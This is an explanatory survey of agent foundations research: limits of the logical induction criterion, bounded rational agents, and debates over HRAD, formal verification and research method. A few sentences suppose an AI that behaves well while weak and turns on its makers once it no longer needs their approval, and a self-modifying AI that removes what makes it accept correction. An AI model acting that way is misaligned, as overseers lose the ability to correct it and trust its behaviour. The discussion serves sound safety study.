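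They also proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Its prices could therefore be nonsense for the first trillion days. So the criterion does not rule out very long-lasting pits, which Zhu had worried about as well as permanent ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch wrote with David Krueger, acknowledges a related gap in the theory, which gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks.

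### Patterns that only a slow trader could spot

The criterion also protects a reasoner only against fast traders. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows very quickly. As far as anyone knows, no fast program can predict these digits, so a logical inductor learns to give each one a 10% chance of being a 7 until it has had time to compute it.

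If somebody discovered a slow method for predicting which of the sentences are true, a trader using it could profit forever. The market would still meet the criterion, because that trader would not be efficiently computable. The market could keep underrating true sentences when they first appeared. It might correct each price only after enough days had passed for an efficiently computable trader, whose computing time grows daily, to run the slow method. What counts as a pit therefore depends on how much computing time the traders have, a consequence of the definition that Zhu's post does not mention.

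The choice of limit is partly a matter of convenience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, calls polynomial time "not crucial to the definition". A stricter limit gives a less capable inductor that can run faster, while a looser one gives an inductor that resists slower traders.

The different versions are closely related. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* presents a theorem that an ordinary inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on form a series that meets the criterion even against traders that use exponential time. An ordinary inductor therefore learns the patterns those slower traders can exploit, but only after enormous delays.

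### Questions that nothing settles

The market can underrate a true sentence forever and still meet the criterion. For example, by Gödel's theorem on consistency, a deductive process that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic will never determine whether its axioms are consistent. Suppose the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles at 20 cents. A trader that buys a share every day cannot exploit the market, because the process never rules out that the sentence is false, so the trader's worst-case loss grows by 20 cents a day without limit.

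The criterion does require the prices of unsettled sentences to be consistent with one another. In an example from the paper, the process proves that at least one of two sentences is true but never proves which. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for a total of 50 cents and be sure that the pair is worth at least $1. If it can keep doing so, it exploits the market. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore be consistent, but it can still start from bad intuitions, which is the worry Bentham's Bulldog raised about careful reflection.

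An inductor in this position is at least open to correction, unlike the man who is certain that his doctors are lying. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probability it assigns to a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove eventually settles strictly between 0 and 1, and that it can take on a new axiom and remain a logical inductor. But if a persistent but uncertain error counts as a pit, meeting the criterion is not enough to avoid one.

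Neither the paper nor Zhu's post applies this to philosophy, but it matters there. No known deductive process will ever prove that taking one box is the right choice in Newcomb's problem. Someone could write that claim as a formal sentence and let traders bet on it, but if nothing ever proved or refuted it, two inductors could assign it different probabilities forever. Both would meet the criterion, provided that each one's probabilities for related sentences were consistent.

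### Actions the agent never tries

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities. An agent that acts on them can keep a mistaken belief by never testing it. For example, an agent might always take a $5 bill over a $10 bill because it believes the sentence "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." Since it never takes the $10, the sentence counts as true. Shares in the sentence are worth $1, and a trader who bet against it would lose. The prices can therefore meet the logical induction criterion while the agent keeps taking the $5.

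*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses this problem by judging an agent's choices as well as its beliefs. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each decision, it picks an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns the actual reward. The theory leaves the rewards of the other options undefined.

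Hypotheses take the place of traders. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions:

- On average, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

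In an example adapted from the paper, an agent must choose each day between a sure 30 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. The agent thinks the tickets are worthless, so it always takes the 30 cents and never finds out that it is wrong. Now suppose a hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents. This is more than the agent's estimate, so the agent has to try some tickets. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the tickets pay 50 cents on average, which is more than the hypothesis promised, so the agent can no longer justify rejecting the hypothesis. It must raise its own estimate to at least 49 cents on all but finitely many days. Since it may not overestimate on average, it must also earn that much, which requires choosing the ticket at least 95% of the time in the long run.

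This way out of the trap depends on repeated experiments. Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that maximise the reward from the present decision, regardless of how it affects later ones. That is reasonable for cheap tickets, but Zhu also wanted a competent reasoner to avoid irreversible catastrophes. An agent that had to test every hypothesis that promised a high enough reward might cause one. Oesterheld and colleagues do not discuss this danger, which follows from combining their condition with Zhu's aim.

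An agent can also get stuck when its beliefs are correct. In *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a 2026 post, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez treats an agent at different times as a series of players who share the same rewards. One informal example is Dean, who works late every night because he does not believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he rested. In a formal version, each player keeps to a poor routine because it expects its successors to respond to any departure by punishing it forever. These expectations are correct, and no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

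The post does not use logical induction, and its agent is trapped by how it acts rather than by what it believes, so the post does not contradict Zhu's claim about epistemic pits. But a trader could not help this agent by correcting its prices, because its predictions are already right. Vazquez Nuñez questions whether the later players would carry out their threat if one of them broke the routine.

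## What formal theories of reasoning are for

The gaps in the logical induction criterion matter more for some purposes than for others. A definition that is only roughly right can still teach people something about good reasoning. But a proof that an AI meets the definition would be worth little if the definition left out something important.

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the arguments for HRAD (the older name for the core of agent foundations) into four cases.

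| Case | What the research should provide | Who has supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with AI safety, such as how flawed decision procedures fail | Wei Dai |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, with or without an exact theory | Nate Soares, Abram Demski and others at MIRI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up | Demski, who expects this to become possible |
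| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do, however people built it | The AI safety researcher John Wentworth |

The incidental utility case is the easiest to defend because it does not rank HRAD against other research. The other three cases imply that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without HRAD. The prediction case is the most demanding because the theory would have to cover every AI, including neural networks that nobody can interpret. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for the prediction case, although some critics seemed to think that MIRI did.

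Zhu's wish for conceptual clarity is a form of deconfusion. His wish for formal verification is harder to classify. Like prediction, verification applies to unreadable systems, but it only requires proving chosen properties of a particular system.

### Understanding what one is building

The commenter who accepted Zhu's first motive and rejected his second thought the purpose of MIRI's logical induction criterion was to understand good reasoning well enough that developers would not be "flying blind". The commenter did not think MIRI meant to use the criterion to check an AI for errors.

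The commenter compared AI researchers to people who want to build a space rocket but have not yet developed calculus or orbital mechanics. With enough trial and error, they might get something off the planet. They would need calculus to work out where the rocket would go, though it would not prove that every part of the rocket works.

Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, summarised MIRI's case in 2017. In his summary, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Designers without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so designers should understand what they are doing before they build it.

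Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda, thought this a decent summary but changed the step about minor mistakes. He expected any large program to have plenty of trivial flaws, and he did not think AGI code had to be proven safe. He worried that some decisions that seem small early on make the system extremely hard to align. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that miss the end of the text can read or overwrite other data, which still causes security flaws decades later.

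The example shows that an early choice can cause serious problems, but it doesn't show that better theory would have prevented that choice. Programmers already knew how to store a string's length, and C's designers chose not to.

Dewey agreed that people should worry about an AI if they had no account of its reasoning that made them confident in it, but he doubted that HRAD would supply one. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest candidates were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

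Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that the field already used. He thought Bayesian probability theory was a better precedent, since it helps researchers justify practical methods that only approximate it. A good theory of logical uncertainty might be useful in the same way.

Other critics deny that the research can produce a theory precise enough to build on. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it. For example, economists have tried to build a theory of markets on individual preferences, and a theory of inflation on markets. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise for this. If he is right, the theories might improve researchers' intuitions but could not support the long series of steps from an ideal reasoner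 to a working AI.

Dewey thought mature HRAD research had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after considering the alternatives, mainly training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted someone to fund the work, partly because few others would and partly because he respected the MIRI researchers who disagreed with him.

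### Proving that a system reasons well

Zhu's *My take on agent foundations* uses ALBA, Paul Christiano's training scheme, to show why proofs about unreadable systems would be valuable. A person first trains a fast agent. The person and many copies of that agent then form a slower but more capable team, which trains the next agent, and so on. An agent that acquires a slightly wrong aim still helps to train its successor, so the error may grow. A proof that each round preserves the original aims would rule this out.

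The logical induction criterion is poorly suited to such a proof because it concerns an infinite sequence of beliefs. No test of a finite part of that sequence can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion.

Any proof would therefore have to start from the program itself. Garrabrant and colleagues have such a proof for their own algorithm, which they designed to resist the traders in the criterion. Nobody designs neural networks this way. Many networks also stop learning when training ends, so they do not keep revising their probabilities as new proofs arrive, and the criterion does not directly apply to them.

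Researchers could try to prove a finite result instead. For example, they could take 50 traders, allow each to lose at most $1, and ask whether any of them gains more than $10 in the first 1,000 days. A computer could check this by running the traders. But the result would not guarantee anything about a 51st trader or about day 1,001, and the researchers would have to justify their choice of traders and limits. The main attraction of the original criterion is that it covers every efficiently computable trader at once, and the finite version would lose that.

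Programmers can already prove that a piece of ordinary software is free of certain memory errors, because they can define those errors exactly. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an epistemic pit or a low-impact action. Even if AI can eventually find proofs about neural networks, people will still have to decide which property of reasoning to prove.

### Getting it right the first time

In a July 2018 post on what he called zero-shot reasoning, Zhu explained more fully why he wanted such guarantees. He meant novel, complex reasoning that one can be justifiably confident, to a high degree, is right on the first attempt. People can do this in mathematics, but elsewhere they usually need several tries. Rockets explode before engineers get them right, and large programs ship with serious bugs.

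His main argument was that careful checking does not reveal faults in the checkers' blind spots. Suppose a plan has 20 parts that must all work, and its makers believe that each has a 99.9% chance of success. They expect the whole plan to succeed 98% of the time, since 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98. But if they have overlooked problems that reduce three of the parts to 80%, the real figure is

0.999¹⁷ × 0.80³ ≈ 0.50.

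The problem gets worse as plans grow. With 100 parts and the same proportion of weak ones, the makers would expect a 90% chance of success, but the real chance would be only about 3%. Zhu's remedy was something like a proof that the makers have covered every relevant case. He noted that Intel once relied on human judgement to check its chips and sold a Pentium processor that made errors in division. Intel now uses formal verification.

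The calculation shows how overconfidence can compound in a long plan, but not that a proof could cover every relevant case. A proof depends on its assumptions, and the makers could have blind spots about those too. Zhu acknowledged that certainty was impossible and said nobody was trying to achieve it. He wanted a framework in which a program could check whether a line of reasoning was sound.

He was most concerned about recursively self-improving AI, which would design better versions of itself, perhaps going through the whole process in less than a year. He gave three rough probabilities:

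- **20%** that people must formalise zero-shot reasoning before they can build AI that enables a "pivotal act", meaning an action that decisively improves humanity's chances of avoiding an AI catastrophe.
- **85%** that they must formalise it before they can build a recursively self-improving AI that they know to be safe.
- **70%** that conceptual progress on it would lead to progress on related problems, such as designing AI that accepts correction.

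A commenter objected that people can test and correct early systems, and that a bad change to an AI will usually make it perform worse rather than give it a dangerous new goal. One example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 well even though a bug in its training penalised it for reaching level 25. A capable AI that wanted to improve itself could also change a copy first and test it on many problems.

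Another commenter replied by citing Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify itself and sometimes broke itself so badly that its programmer had to notice and restart it. The commenter also worried that an AI might make many changes that each seemed worth the risk, although a policy of accepting such risks would eventually lead to disaster. Zhu shared this worry.

Testing cannot catch every failure either. Dewey also hoped to learn from early failures, but accepted that some would appear only in very capable systems. For example, an AI might behave well while it is weak and act against its makers once it no longer needs their approval.

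Zhu eventually conceded that zero-shot reasoning would probably not help much with the first AGI, and that relying on human input was probably fine for less ambitious systems. He still worried that a later AI might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking within hours, leaving no time for correction. The objector thought this had almost no chance of happening with the first AGI, and expected people to have help from very capable AI by the time they faced anything similar. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how suddenly AI would improve, which a theory of reasoning does not settle.

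Zhu also wanted to start early because he hoped that visible progress on the theory would persuade governments and companies not to build self-improving AI until researchers had finished the theory. The objector doubted that mathematical research was the best way to persuade them.

### Critch's assessment

Critch reached a similar conclusion about compounding risk, but he was thinking about a whole society of AI systems rather than one long plan. In November 2020, Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas of research. His scores, which he called "entirely subjective", included these for agent foundations:

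| Measure | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness to existential safety | 3 |
| Educational value | 8 |
| Neglect in 2015 | 9 |
| Neglect in 2020 | 8 |
| Expected neglect in 2030 | 7 |

Critch used "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks as serious as human extinction. Agent foundations came seventh for helpfulness, well behind interpretability and accountability in machine learning, which both scored 8. It came first for educational value, because he thought it did the best job of questioning assumptions that might be wrong.

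The low score for helpfulness partly reflects the danger of misuse. A better understanding of how people make decisions might help advertisers control public opinion, and a better theory of decision-making might help someone build a powerful system hostile to human existence. Critch therefore did not expect an arbitrary contribution to be helpful, but he thought work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful. Similarly, according to Rice and Manheim, Dai gave the risk of speeding up AI as a reason for stopping his own decision theory research.

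Critch argued that the field matters because AI systems will make so many decisions. Suppose they perform some operation a million times, and any one of those operations could cause a catastrophe. To be just 55% sure that all of them are safe, people need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one, on average. The 99.9% confidence in Zhu's example would be far too low, since a thousand independent operations, each 99.9% likely to succeed, would all succeed only 37% of the time. Critch concluded that people need to understand agents and their basic operations very well.

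But Critch thought that understanding one agent, such as Zhu's competent reasoner, would not be enough for safety. About half his motivation for writing the post was a concern that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI, while the real world will have many of both. He wanted researchers to apply insights from agent foundations to interpretability, fairness, accountability and computational social choice, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences.

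Critch estimated in 2020 that around half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI. The Agent Foundations team has since separated from MIRI, so the field may now be more neglected than he expected.

### The dispute over method

By 2025 researchers could experiment on powerful AI systems, and those in agent foundations had to explain why they mostly did not. Alex Altair, who runs a fellowship in the field, gave his answer that August in the LessWrong post *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. He is trying to understand something in the real world, as scientists do, but he works almost entirely by formulating and proving theorems.

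Altair argued that experiments would not help him at this stage. The very powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He thinks existing models do not display the phenomenon that interests him. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents and now need to understand it. He compared the field to the theory of computation, which people largely worked out before they had modern computers.

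One critic replied that this comparison assumes what Altair needs to show. Computation turned out to have a simple, general mathematical theory, but no one has found such a theory for many other ideas that seem clear. Researchers also remember the elegant theories that proved useful and forget the many more that did not. The critic added that humans and current AI systems are both at least partly agents. If a theory explains nothing about either, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first AGI.

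Altair answered that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he intends to apply his results. After more than three years of work, he did not yet have a theory with strong claims, so he had nothing to test. That is a fair reason for not running experiments yet, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the work is succeeding.

Another commenter compared the field to string theory in physics and complained of its "persistent failure" to connect idealised models with real systems. As a counterexample, one researcher had used the theory of Solomonoff induction to predict that language models would be fairly good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs without special training, and they apparently were. There was also evidence that training models on a similar task first made them better at predicting text. The researcher called the connection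 "very loose", but people could check the prediction against real systems. The example supports using Solomonoff induction as a model of learning more than it supports MIRI's work on decision theory or trust.

In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, questioned the claim in his title. People in the field often use it to argue that developers should delay advanced AI until researchers have done the necessary mathematics. Wyeth put the chance that the claim is inaccurate at about 65%. He argued that statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already offer many powerful concepts for describing agents, and he suspected that agency resembles biological life, which has some general principles but many different mechanisms. He recommended studying particular confusions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let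 another correct it.

If Wyeth is right, Zhu's hope for a single exact definition of good reasoning may be misplaced. Researchers might need separate theories for different aspects of good reasoning, which would be closer to the "loose collections of desiderata" that Zhu wanted to replace. Wyeth also pointed out that even an agent built on sound theory tends to become hard to interpret as it learns, so its makers could know that it reasons well without knowing what it believes.

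A commenter replied that the slogan does not mean researchers lack a theory. In the commenter's view, they have expected utility maximisation, but its anomalies suggest that a better theory can be found, as problems in physics did before Einstein. Wyeth saw no reason to expect an elegant theory for reasoners with limited computing power. He also considered AI safety an engineering problem, more like landing on the Moon than discovering relativity. Another commenter accepted the Moon comparison but thought researchers had only reached about the stage of the basic rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903.

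Others doubted that anyone could study the safety questions separately. An AI that can modify itself might remove whatever makes it accept correction, so its designers need to know which parts of a mind will last. That may require a general theory of minds. Wyeth agreed that people lack the concepts needed to align AI, but he thought it a strategic mistake to study what a mind is in order to understand something narrower, such as trust.
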